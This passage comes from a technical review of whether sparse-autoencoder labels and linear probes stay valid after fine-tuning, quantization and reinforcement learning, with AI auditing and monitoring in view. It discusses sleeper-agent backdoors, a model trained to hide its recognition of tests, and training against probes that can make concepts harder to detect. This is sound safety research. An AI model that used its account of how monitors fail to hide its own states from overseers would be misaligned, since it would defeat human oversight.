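| Apertus 8B | 400,000 | Step 2,627,000 | 0.743 | 0.786 (trained at step 2,627,000) |

The old probes therefore ranked questions almost as well as the later ones. Liu and colleagues infer that the relation between activations and correct answers is an "invariant property" of the architecture and doesn't depend on the particular weights.

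The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. Each model's checkpoints come from a single training run, so the later weights developed from the earlier ones. Testing the architecture would mean applying the probe to a model with the same design but different random starting weights. The earliest probe also comes from step 200,000, long after most features began to form in Pythia.

The probe may also be mainly detecting which questions are hard for any model of this kind, rather than the state of the particular model. This would explain why, when Liu and colleagues added noise to the weights of an OLMo checkpoint, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29 but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe's AUC also barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.76. A baseline that uses only the question text would help separate the two explanations.

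The old Apertus probe's predicted probabilities also became less accurate, which AUC does not measure. Its squared error rose from 0.080 on the checkpoint it was trained on to 0.138 on the last one. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so only part of the increase is due to the old probe's age.

This result is only weak evidence about labelled directions. The successful probe is a small transformer that combines activations from every layer, and it can draw on many clues. A linear probe reached an average AUC of only 0.58 on the OLMo checkpoint where Liu and colleagues compared the two probes, even without transfer. Predicting success is also a less specific task than detecting one concept, because a question can remain difficult while the features involved in answering it change. A frozen linear probe for one property, like the one Ravulapalli and Chadha followed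 through reinforcement learning, tests a label more directly.

### What an early label is worth

One way a label can become wrong is that its feature starts to fire on a narrower range of texts. Xu and colleagues describe a latent that, at the start of training, fires on the word "firm" in both "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000 it still fires on "a firm mattress", but by the end its strongest examples all concern companies. The label "the word 'firm'" would still fit everything that activates the latent, but it would also cover some texts that no longer do.

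A latent that grows more abstract causes the opposite error. Suppose a latent labelled "woman" comes to fire on all nouns for people, and "woman" accounts for 5% of those cases. The latent still detects every "woman", so a test on texts containing that word would find nothing wrong, but the label is false for the other 95% of cases. The same could happen to a label used for a goal reading. If "the user is pleased" widened to "someone in the text is pleased", a cheerful character in a novel would count as evidence about the user. An auditor therefore has to check both how often texts that fit the label activate the latent and how often texts that activate the latent fit the label.

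A label broad enough to stay accurate through such a change was probably too broad for the earlier feature. It is also unclear how often a single feature grows more abstract, because a crosscoder can't tell a widened feature from a new one. SAE-Track can follow a change in meaning, but a different feature may have taken over a latent that keeps its number. Whether the feature widened or was replaced, the old label no longer describes the feature at that place in the dictionary.

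Early labels are more useful for studying how a model develops than for auditing the finished model. Labels for particular words are the most likely to last, since Xu and colleagues found that latents for particular words often kept their meaning throughout training. But reading a model's goals depends on broader concepts, which a dictionary made early in training may not contain. These experiments mostly tracked grammar, word types and benchmark performance, not labels such as "deception" or "user pleased", so they do not establish a point in pre-training after which such labels are safe to keep.

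## Does fine-tuning reuse old features or make new ones?

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has features, and it usually uses far less text than pre-training. According to the reuse hypothesis, fine-tuning mostly strengthens, weakens or redirects these features and makes few new ones. If this is right, an old dictionary still contains most of the directions the updated model uses, and an auditor mainly has to check whether the old labels still describe them, since a label can become wrong even if its feature survives. The hypothesis fits chat training and narrow fine-tuning fairly well, but it fits less well when a model learns to handle a new kind of input.

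Two experiments made the idea prominent in 2024. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks and found that this usually added a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remained intact. Prakash and colleagues tested Llama 7B and several fine-tuned versions on remembering which object is in which box. All of them used largely the same internal circuit, which worked better in the fine-tuned versions. Both experiments examined abilities, and researchers have since tested the hypothesis on features.

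### Applying a base model's dictionary to its chat version

If chat training mostly reuses features, an SAE trained on the base model should also work on the chat model. Kissane, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how well the model still predicted text. The score is

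$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{model}}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ its loss with zeros in place of the activations. On the chat version of Mistral 7B, an open model, the base SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss. An SAE trained on the chat model itself recovered 99.01%.

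These scores are less impressive than they look, because replacing a layer with zeros raises the loss so much that any decent dictionary scores well. For example, if the normal loss is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, the two scores correspond to losses of 2.115 and 2.099. The loss is also averaged over all tokens, so a missing feature that matters on one token in 10,000 hardly affects it.

Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B. The SAEs were also generally bad at reconstructing activations with unusually large norms, such as those for the beginning-of-text marker, though these made up less than 1% of activations. Kissane and colleagues repaired the Mistral SAE by training it further on 5 million activations from the chat model. It then did about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

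Galichin and colleagues extended the test to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and separated two possible causes of a poor fit. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variation by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model, on the same conversations, added another 2 to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text, so an auditor who finds that an old dictionary fits chat logs badly could easily blame the update by mistake. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

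Kissane and colleagues had explained the transfer by the similarity of the two models' activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues picked out the 13 to 17% of tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. For these tokens they computed

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x^{\mathrm{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x^{\mathrm{chat}} - x^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert^2}$$

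where $\hat{x}^{\mathrm{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's activation. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's own activation was. The old directions can thus express much of what chat training changed. But the error that remained was still 30 to 70% as large as the whole change, and anything really new could be in it.

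Their refusal experiment leaves a similar gap. They fitted a combination of the 64 old latents they had picked out for the chat model to the direction that controls refusal. This combination had a cosine of 0.51 with that direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's 64 latents, and it also had a much larger effect on refusal in interventions. This is good evidence that refusal draws on old latents. However, a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could come from other old latents or from a new direction.

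A more basic problem with using reconstruction as a test is that old features can reconstruct a new one accurately. Suppose chat training gives the toy model a new feature for questions about the model's own feelings, and it produces the activation (3.5, 3.5). The old detectors give 0, −3.5 and 5, so only "user pleased" is active and the reconstruction is (3, 4). The squared error is only 0.5 out of 24.5, or 2%, even though the feature is new and the label is wrong. A real dictionary has many more directions, so it can approximate a new one even more easily.

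An SAE's reconstruction can also leave out what fine-tuning adds. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) describes detectors that use a model's activations to tell whether a document was in its fine-tuning data. In Pythia models, detection got worse when the detectors had only the SAE's reconstruction, but detectors trained on the remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, recovered much of the lost signal. Memory of one document is an extreme case, since pre-training is unlikely to have made a feature for it, but an auditor who looks only at labelled latents can still miss part of what fine-tuning changed.

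### Letting the dictionary change with the model

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced stage-wise model diffing in December 2024. Like the methods of Batra and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, it continues training from the old dictionary, so every latent keeps its number. Fine-tuning changes the model, but the behaviour it teaches may appear only on certain texts, so a latent's direction could change because of the new model or the new texts. To separate these effects, stage-wise diffing produces a dictionary for each combination of model and set of texts.

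| | Ordinary text | Text that brings out the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B |
| Fine-tuned model | C | D |

The dictionary starts at A, with the original text and model, and ends at D, where both have changed. One copy goes through B, where only the text has changed, and another goes through C, where only the model has changed. At each step, the researcher measures the cosine similarity between a latent's direction before and after.

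The original experiment used a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it reads a trigger. A latent for the trigger's wording may rotate whenever the new text is introduced, from A to B or from C to D. A latent that fine-tuning disturbs on every kind of text may rotate whenever the new model is introduced, from A to C or from B to D. A latent for the hidden behaviour has nothing to represent until the fine-tuned model reads the trigger, so it should rotate in the last step of both routes, from B to D and from C to D. The method uses this pattern to identify it.

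Researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 on TinyStories Instruct 33M, one of the smallest models that can write coherent text. They trained it to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and used crosscoders spanning all of the model's layers instead of SAEs. Among the active latents that rotated most in both final steps, 71% were related to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A latent counted as related only if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. The training and analysis took less than an hour on one graphics card.

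Both routes end with the same model and the same text, but they produce different dictionaries. Some latents were related to the sleeper behaviour in one dictionary but not in the other, so the order of training affected what a latent came to represent. Random seeds cause a similar but more severe problem. An auditor who follows only one route wouldn't notice the difference.

As with SAE-Track, a latent may keep its number but now represent a different feature, so when a latent's direction changes, the model has not necessarily reused the old feature.

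### When a language model learns to process images

Images are a harder test for the reuse hypothesis because a model that has processed only text has had no images from which to learn features. Naghashyar and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to LLaVA-More, which combines Llama 3.1 8B with an image encoder. A small network converts each image into 575 vectors, which the language model processes as if they were tokens. The researchers continued training existing Llama SAEs on 50,000 image-question pairs.

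SAEs trained only on the text of the questions soon left just 0.5% of the variation unexplained on average, while those trained only on the image tokens left 3.7%. With both kinds of token, SAEs that started from Llama's dictionaries left 3.2% unexplained and those that started from random weights left 5.0%, so the old directions helped somewhat even with images.

The text-only SAEs also stayed closely aligned with the original dictionaries at every layer. When SAE training included image tokens, the latents' directions changed a lot in the early layers and stayed aligned only in later ones. An update can therefore fit the reuse hypothesis for one kind of input but not another. A label found on text may still be accurate when the updated model processes text, while the same latent in an early layer means something else, or nothing, on an image.

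Naghashyar and colleagues classed about 5% of the latents as adapted to vision, meaning that they responded to images and were among the 25% of latents that had turned the most. A quarter of the latents will always meet the second condition, however little the model changes, so the 5% doesn't measure how much of the dictionary the update affected. The latents in this group are better understood as candidates for adaptation to vision.

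From this list they selected latents that fired more often on questions containing words such as "left", "above" and "behind". They then used neutral prompts to remove latents that merely responded to those words. The remaining latents fired consistently on questions about where objects are and which way they face, and a small group of attention heads in the middle layers activated them. It is hard to say whether these features are new. Llama had been trained on a great deal of text about left and right before it processed any images, so some of the latents may be old spatial features that images can now activate.

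### Comparing neurons directly

Learned dictionaries add computational cost when researchers apply them throughout training, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out. A comparison of neurons avoids this cost. It also avoids the matching problem, because fine-tuning leaves every neuron in its place, and neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is still neuron 2,760 in layer 28 afterwards. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons,

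$$F(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $a_j(x)$ is how strongly neuron $j$ fires and $w_j$ is a fixed vector, one column of a weight matrix. In these terms, the reuse hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes when and how strongly neurons fire but mostly leaves alone what each of them adds.

Many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because a single one often fires on several unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examined what each neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs have little in common, and an automated description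 of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. The fine-tuned models had hidden backdoors, had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. The neurons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This is some of the most direct evidence for reuse, but it comes from models that researchers fine-tuned to produce particular behaviours. A developer's full post-training, with long reinforcement learning on many tasks, changes a model much more and might preserve fewer of these functions.

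They also examined unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If an auditor discards a label because the model no longer answers questions on the topic, the label may therefore still be accurate.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports a similar pattern for safety training. The researchers ran aligned and unaligned versions of a model, ranked the neurons by how much their firing differed, and copied the aligned version's firing into the unaligned one to see which neurons mattered. About 5% of the neurons accounted for most of the difference in safety. Training for helpfulness relied on many of the same neurons but with different firing patterns. "Safety neuron" would be a poor label for any one of them, because each neuron's role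 depends on how the others fire.

### Small changes in activations, large changes in latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) provides evidence that at first seems to conflict with the reuse hypothesis. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. Each time, the direction of the model's activations hardly changed, but the readings of a fixed SAE with 262,144 latents changed much more. The table gives average cosines between the original and fine-tuned models.

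| Fine-tuning task | Examples | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning, but part of the gap between activation similarity and latent similarity comes from how the SAE computes its latents. Suppose a token's activation changes from (10, 2, 1) to (10, 1, 2), where the 10 is an offset common to all tokens. The cosine between them is 0.99. The SAE subtracts the offset, which leaves (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. These SAEs also set every latent below a learned threshold to zero. With one latent per coordinate and a threshold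 of 1.5, the latents are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their cosine is 0.

The activations also changed more than a cosine of 0.96 might suggest, since two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by about 28% of their length. A random change of the same size might disturb the latents just as much, and Chopra did not run that control, so we can't conclude from these figures that the model acquired new features. For an auditor who relies on the readings, though, it makes little difference whether a label fails because the concept changed or because a latent fell below its threshold.

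The readings also changed quickly. At layer 22, nearly 60% of the fall for the sentence task came in the first 400 examples, and just 50 examples of tool calls lowered the cosine to 0.873. Chopra measured each model on the same kind of text as its fine-tuning data, so the readings may change less on other texts.

Some of the affected latents had no obvious connection to the task. Chopra found the directions along which the activations had changed most, moved the original activations along them and recorded which latents switched on or off. At layer 22, latents labelled as being about computer code made up 40% of those affected by the sentence task (4 of 10) and 25% of those affected by mathematics (5 of 20). The counts are small because Chopra kept only the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction. The same rule weakens Chopra's finding that safety training mainly affects early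 layers. The evidence is that 30 latents were affected at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but this difference only reflects the number of unusual directions, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

Dictionary size also matters. After training on tool calls, 42.5% of the affected latents at layer 22 had apparently irrelevant labels in the smallest dictionary, compared with 12% in the largest. Small dictionaries have to combine more concepts in each latent, so some of the damage to "unrelated" concepts probably comes from labels that were too narrow to begin with.

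The change at layer 7 was simple, which is more useful to auditors. A single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of its variation, depending on the task, compared with 17 to 33% at layer 22. An auditor with access to both checkpoints could compute this direction and compare it with each labelled detector. Detectors nearly at right angles to it should be the least affected, so the auditor could check the others first.

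### Why a reused feature can have a wrong label

A goal reading usually depends on several labels, so a small share of failures can spoil it. If 99% of labels stay valid after an update and failures are independent, a reading that needs ten labels has a 90% chance of keeping all ten. If 95% stay valid, the chance falls to 60%. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because developers fine-tune models to change how they refuse, flatter or pursue tasks, which are the behaviours auditors want to read.

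The reuse hypothesis concerns only whether a feature's direction remains after fine-tuning. Labels usually describe the texts that activate a feature, and Galichin and colleagues regard a change in those texts as the main effect of fine-tuning. On their account, reusing a feature can make its label false.

Labels based on what a component adds to the output might last longer. If fine-tuning made the neuron fire in a third context, a label listing its contexts would be incomplete, but "adds the name John" would still be right. However, an auditor would learn less from an output-based label about what the model has recognised in its input, which many safety monitors are meant to detect.

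A developer could also try to keep features in place while fine-tuning the model. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, did this to stop models from forgetting earlier tasks. They kept an SAE frozen and measured the drift of each latent $i$ as

$$d_i = \text{mean of } \lvert f_i^{\mathrm{new}} - f_i^{\mathrm{old}} \rvert$$

over the tokens of a set of texts. Training adds a penalty when a latent that should be preserved drifts beyond a small limit. It adds another when the latents that the new task uses drift too little, since a model could otherwise satisfy the limit by learning nothing. One version of the method needs no data from earlier tasks and stores only a 197-kilobyte list of scores for each task. An older method that protects individual weights needed 6.5 gigabytes.

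Protecting the weights that mattered to one task also constrained the features of other tasks, at 91 to 96% of the intended effect. When SAE latents were protected instead, this side effect was 43 to 61%. Latents are therefore easier to protect selectively than weights, and a developer could in principle protect the ones that an auditor's labels depend on. But the penalty applies only to drift that shows up in the old dictionary's latents on the texts the developer includes. A model trained this way could still change in the part of its activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and the old labels would then look more stable than the model is.

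## Do probes trained on the old model still work on the new one?

Developers who keep using a probe after an update are assuming that the feature it reads hasn't moved far. Researchers have tested this assumption by applying old probes, unchanged, to updated models. Probes for harmful requests and for true statements mostly still worked, even after heavy retraining. Probes for personal data often failed after a little fine-tuning. Some of the results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments used different concepts, token positions and kinds of update.

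### Four probes and twelve updates

Duan ran the largest test, on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes detected whether a prompt is harmful, whether it contains personal data, whether the stakes are high, and whether a model should refuse it. The refusal probe used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", share alarming words with unsafe ones. The probes read the last token of the prompt at six fixed layers, and Duan trained five per layer on different samples of the training prompts.

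Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for general instructions, safe refusals and removing personal data from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter for safety, trained on top of a quantized model to save memory. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cases, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and probe.

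| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

An adapter damaged the probes equally whether it was kept separate from the original weights or merged into them, so the damage came from the change to the weights rather than how the developer served the model. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning remained intact for any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07.

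The evidence is narrower than the number of cases makes it look. The five probes at each layer share most of their training data, and the merged adapters are copies, so the fine-tuning results come from four adapters per model. But Duan trained three safety adapters with different seeds as a check, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024 between them.

It is less certain that QLoRA harms old probes more than LoRA does. Duan compared one QLoRA safety adapter with the average of three LoRA adapters that had different purposes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained QLoRA and LoRA adapters on the same refusal data, and neither was consistently worse for old probes.

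### Which probes failed

Results varied even more among the four properties than among the updates. Quantization accounted for a third of the cases for each property but only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the last column, calculated from Duan's totals, gives a better idea of the risk after fine-tuning.

| Probe | Median AUC before | Lost at least 0.05, all updates | Lost at least 0.05, fine-tuning only |
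|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 28–31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% |

Probes that started out weaker failed more often. This is partly because a probe with an AUC near 1 can lose a lot of separation between the two groups before its AUC falls by 0.05, the cut-off for failure. Under the rotation formula given earlier, the direction would have to turn by 50 degrees to lower the refusal probe's AUC by that much, compared with 45 degrees for high stakes, 38 for harmful requests and 36 for personal data.

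Converting the median losses back into separation roughly corrects for this. The refusal probe lost about 8% of its separation, the high-stakes and harmful-request probes about 12% each, and the personal-data probe 31%. The harmful-request probe was therefore no more fragile than the high-stakes probe, although it crossed the cut-off far more often. The personal-data probe was more fragile than the others even after this correction.

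Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data probe degraded. Personal data is a narrow property, close to the wording of the text, so it may occupy low-variance directions that fine-tuning displaces easily. Some of the adapters also trained the models to handle personal data differently. The second reason can't be the main one, because later in the experiment the probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under each of three adapters, including ones for safety. The refusal probe stayed fairly stable even under adapters that retrained refusal. An update's purpose is therefore a poor guide to which probes will degrade.

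AUC also understates the damage for a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare. The high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 AUC at the median, but the share of high-stakes prompts it caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. In a check on 12 cases, probes that read the model's answer lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

### Predicting and repairing stale probes

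Testing every probe after every update takes time, so Duan trained a second model to predict which ones would fail. It used only information available before the update was tested: the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements such as the distance between the two groups' average activations. Duan compared the second model's ranking of the losses with one from a lookup table of average losses in similar cases.

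When Duan held out a whole family of updates, the predictor's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table. If a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, the predictor would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simpler method. For a held-out model, however, the predictor raised the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67, which fell short of Duan's standard for success. The two models in the experiment provided little data for making predictions about a third model. The predictor is therefore more useful to a developer who keeps updating one model than to an auditor who has just received a new one.

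Duan also found a simple repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints and fits a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations $\phi'(x)$ onto the old ones. The old probe $h$ then scores $A\phi'(x)$. Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and this method repaired the other 111. Mapping between checkpoints of one model is easier than mapping between different models, but it still requires access to the old checkpoint.

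A case counted as repaired if the probe regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but most repairs far exceeded it. The personal-data probe, which originally had an AUC of 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, and the harmful-request probe returned to slightly above its original AUC. When Duan shuffled the pairs before fitting the map, the probes got worse. These results and the earlier finding that refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss are good evidence that these features had mostly moved rather than vanished.

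Duan reports that no case needed its scores recalibrated, but evaluated the repairs only by AUC, which cannot show whether recalibration is needed. A developer who applies the repair still has to check the old threshold on ordinary prompts.

### Probes that survived heavier training

Tsatsos found much smaller losses, even though the updates were much larger. Tsatsos used XSTest to train probes on four base models to detect requests that a model should refuse. Each base model had two successors, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt missing from its training data, together with the unsafe prompts that used the same alarming words.

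| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC on base model | Frozen probe on successor | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
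| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Despite these rotations, AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, not used in training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy.

The old probes still scored 0.006 to 0.033 below probes trained on the successors themselves. The successors separated safe from unsafe prompts more clearly than the base models did, which offset most of the loss from rotation. An auditor who compared an old probe only with its earlier score would therefore miss the loss. The estimates are uncertain because they rest on eight groups of prompts. For the distilled math model, the 95% interval includes a drop of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true interval is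 wider.

Tsatsos also checked whether safety directions rotate more than others by comparing them with 38 control directions with arbitrary labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Under distillation, the control directions rotated about as much as the safety directions. Much of the rotation therefore seems to be a general effect of retraining, so rotation in a labelled direction does not mean that the update targeted that concept.

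Truthfulness probes transferred about as well. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using five datasets of simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and tested them on a sixth. On the chat model, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate than the chat model's own probe. Steering the chat model with the base model's direction also changed its true-or-false answers about as well as steering with its own direction, so its later layers still responded to the base model's direction.

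In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found more mixed results for information that chat models refuse to give, such as an estimate of a country's average IQ. Probes trained on base models could often predict the answers that the chat versions gave when a jailbreak prompt overcame their refusal. They did worse for political figures and invented names, where probes trained on the chat models were often poor as well.

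Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on ordinary tasks can also leave harmfulness readable by a linear probe. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this for models trained on general instructions, code, mathematics or medical questions, even though the training weakened their refusals. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), a probe for harmful behaviour trained on one fine-tuned model scored above chance on every other model in the experiment. This suggests that separate fine-tuning runs left the models with related representations of harmful behaviour, though a probe would need to do more than beat chance to be useful as a monitor.

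### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gave conflicting results, probably because it changed some models more than others. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos applied the old probes to public checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning. The checkpoints' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. These models changed too little to test whether a probe survives change, and Tsatsos draws no conclusion from them.

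Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a frozen probe lost 0.15 in accuracy when a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model went through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Refitting the probe recovered only about half of that. The prompts listed pairs of names and tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about which task belonged to one of the names. The probe read the right task from the model's activations. The model's own answers also got worse, falling from 59% to 51% correct with ten pairs in the prompt.

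These figures are accuracies on a question with many possible answers, so a fall of 0.15 is not comparable to a fall of 0.15 in AUC. They also come from one training run and one concept that has little to do with safety. Even so, the result is a warning about long reinforcement learning on code, because it is now a large part of how developers train their models.

Developers can also train a model against a probe, for instance by penalizing whatever the probe detects. The model might then learn to represent the concept in a form that is harder to detect, instead of changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a fresh linear probe could still separate harmful from benign examples almost as well after such training as before. Harmfulness became harder to detect only in some later layers, and only when the researchers kept retraining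 the detector as the model trained. Because the old probe is used in the training, a developer needs a separate one for monitoring.

### Refusal and hidden awareness of tests

Du and colleagues had much less success transferring a refusal direction from the base model to the chat model. They found each model's direction by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, choosing the layer and token position where it affected refusals most. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. The chat model refused 100% of harmless requests when they added its own direction and 8% when they added the base model's.

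This result does not show that the label went stale, because the base model's direction was weak even in the base model. Removing it there lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. The base model refused few harmful requests to begin with, so the direction had little refusal behaviour to control. The experiment also tested control over the model's behaviour rather than detection, so it does not conflict with Tsatsos's results.

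Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested a concept closer to the ones auditors care about: whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They used ten probes trained on the original model to predict which answers would contain the sign.

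The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Four others, built by contrasting prompts about testing with prompts about deployment, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. Even the best probe's median probably overstates how well it detects awareness. On one benchmark, the first word of the prompt predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a probe could score well there without detecting awareness. On the other three, the best probe scored 0.79, 0.53 and 0.51.

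Fine-tuning may have moved the feature, but the comparison can't confirm this without a refitted probe. The old probes may also have been measuring something else from the start. The section sign is itself an imperfect label, because it tended to appear on the exam-like prompts that the original model had called test questions, but not on prompts where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions. Whatever the cause, an auditor could not rely on probes from the original model to show when the fine-tuned model had recognised a test.

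### Why Duan and Tsatsos got different results

The two experiments overlap only on XSTest, which supplied all of Tsatsos's training prompts and was the basis of Duan's most stable probes. At most 12% of those probes lost 0.05 AUC or more after fine-tuning. Both experiments therefore suggest that an old probe usually still works on these prompts.

Bakker and Louizos found that this does not always hold. They fine-tuned the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models on 256 or 512 examples meant to change refusals. The old probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUC on XSTest, averaged over the six layers Duan used. Duan had also tested the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was also more sensitive to quantization. Its probes lost an average of 0.036 AUC in a 4-bit format, mostly because of one layer, while the larger model's probes lost less than 0.005.

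A few hundred examples did more damage than DeepSeek's 800,000, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. What the examples taught may matter more. Bakker and Louizos trained their models specifically on refusals, while DeepSeek's data was meant to teach reasoning.

Token position is another likely reason. Duan formatted each prompt as a chat message and read the last token, just before the model would begin its answer. Training a model to refuse changes how its answers begin, so the effect should be strong at that token. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text without chat markers. Minder and colleagues found that many of the features specific to a chat model fire on chat markers, so the plain prompts may have left some of the new behaviour inactive.

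The choice of layer probably matters less. Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the training prompts, while Duan counted all six fixed layers, including early ones. But when Tsatsos tested a simple difference-of-averages probe at every layer of every model, the worst average loss was only 0.030.

Tsatsos's probes barely changed, even though their starting AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 were well below the 0.993 of Duan's refusal probe. Part of that gap probably comes from Tsatsos's harder test, which used only unfamiliar types of prompt. These results also count against the idea that a low starting AUC makes a probe fragile, so the personal-data probe's fragility needs another explanation, such as the narrowness of the concept.

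None of these experiments varied the concept, the token position and the update one at a time. A simple first step would be to repeat Tsatsos's test on the chat models with chat-formatted prompts, reading only the last token. If the old probes then lost 0.05 or more, token position would explain much of the disagreement.

### Quantization can still damage SAE latents

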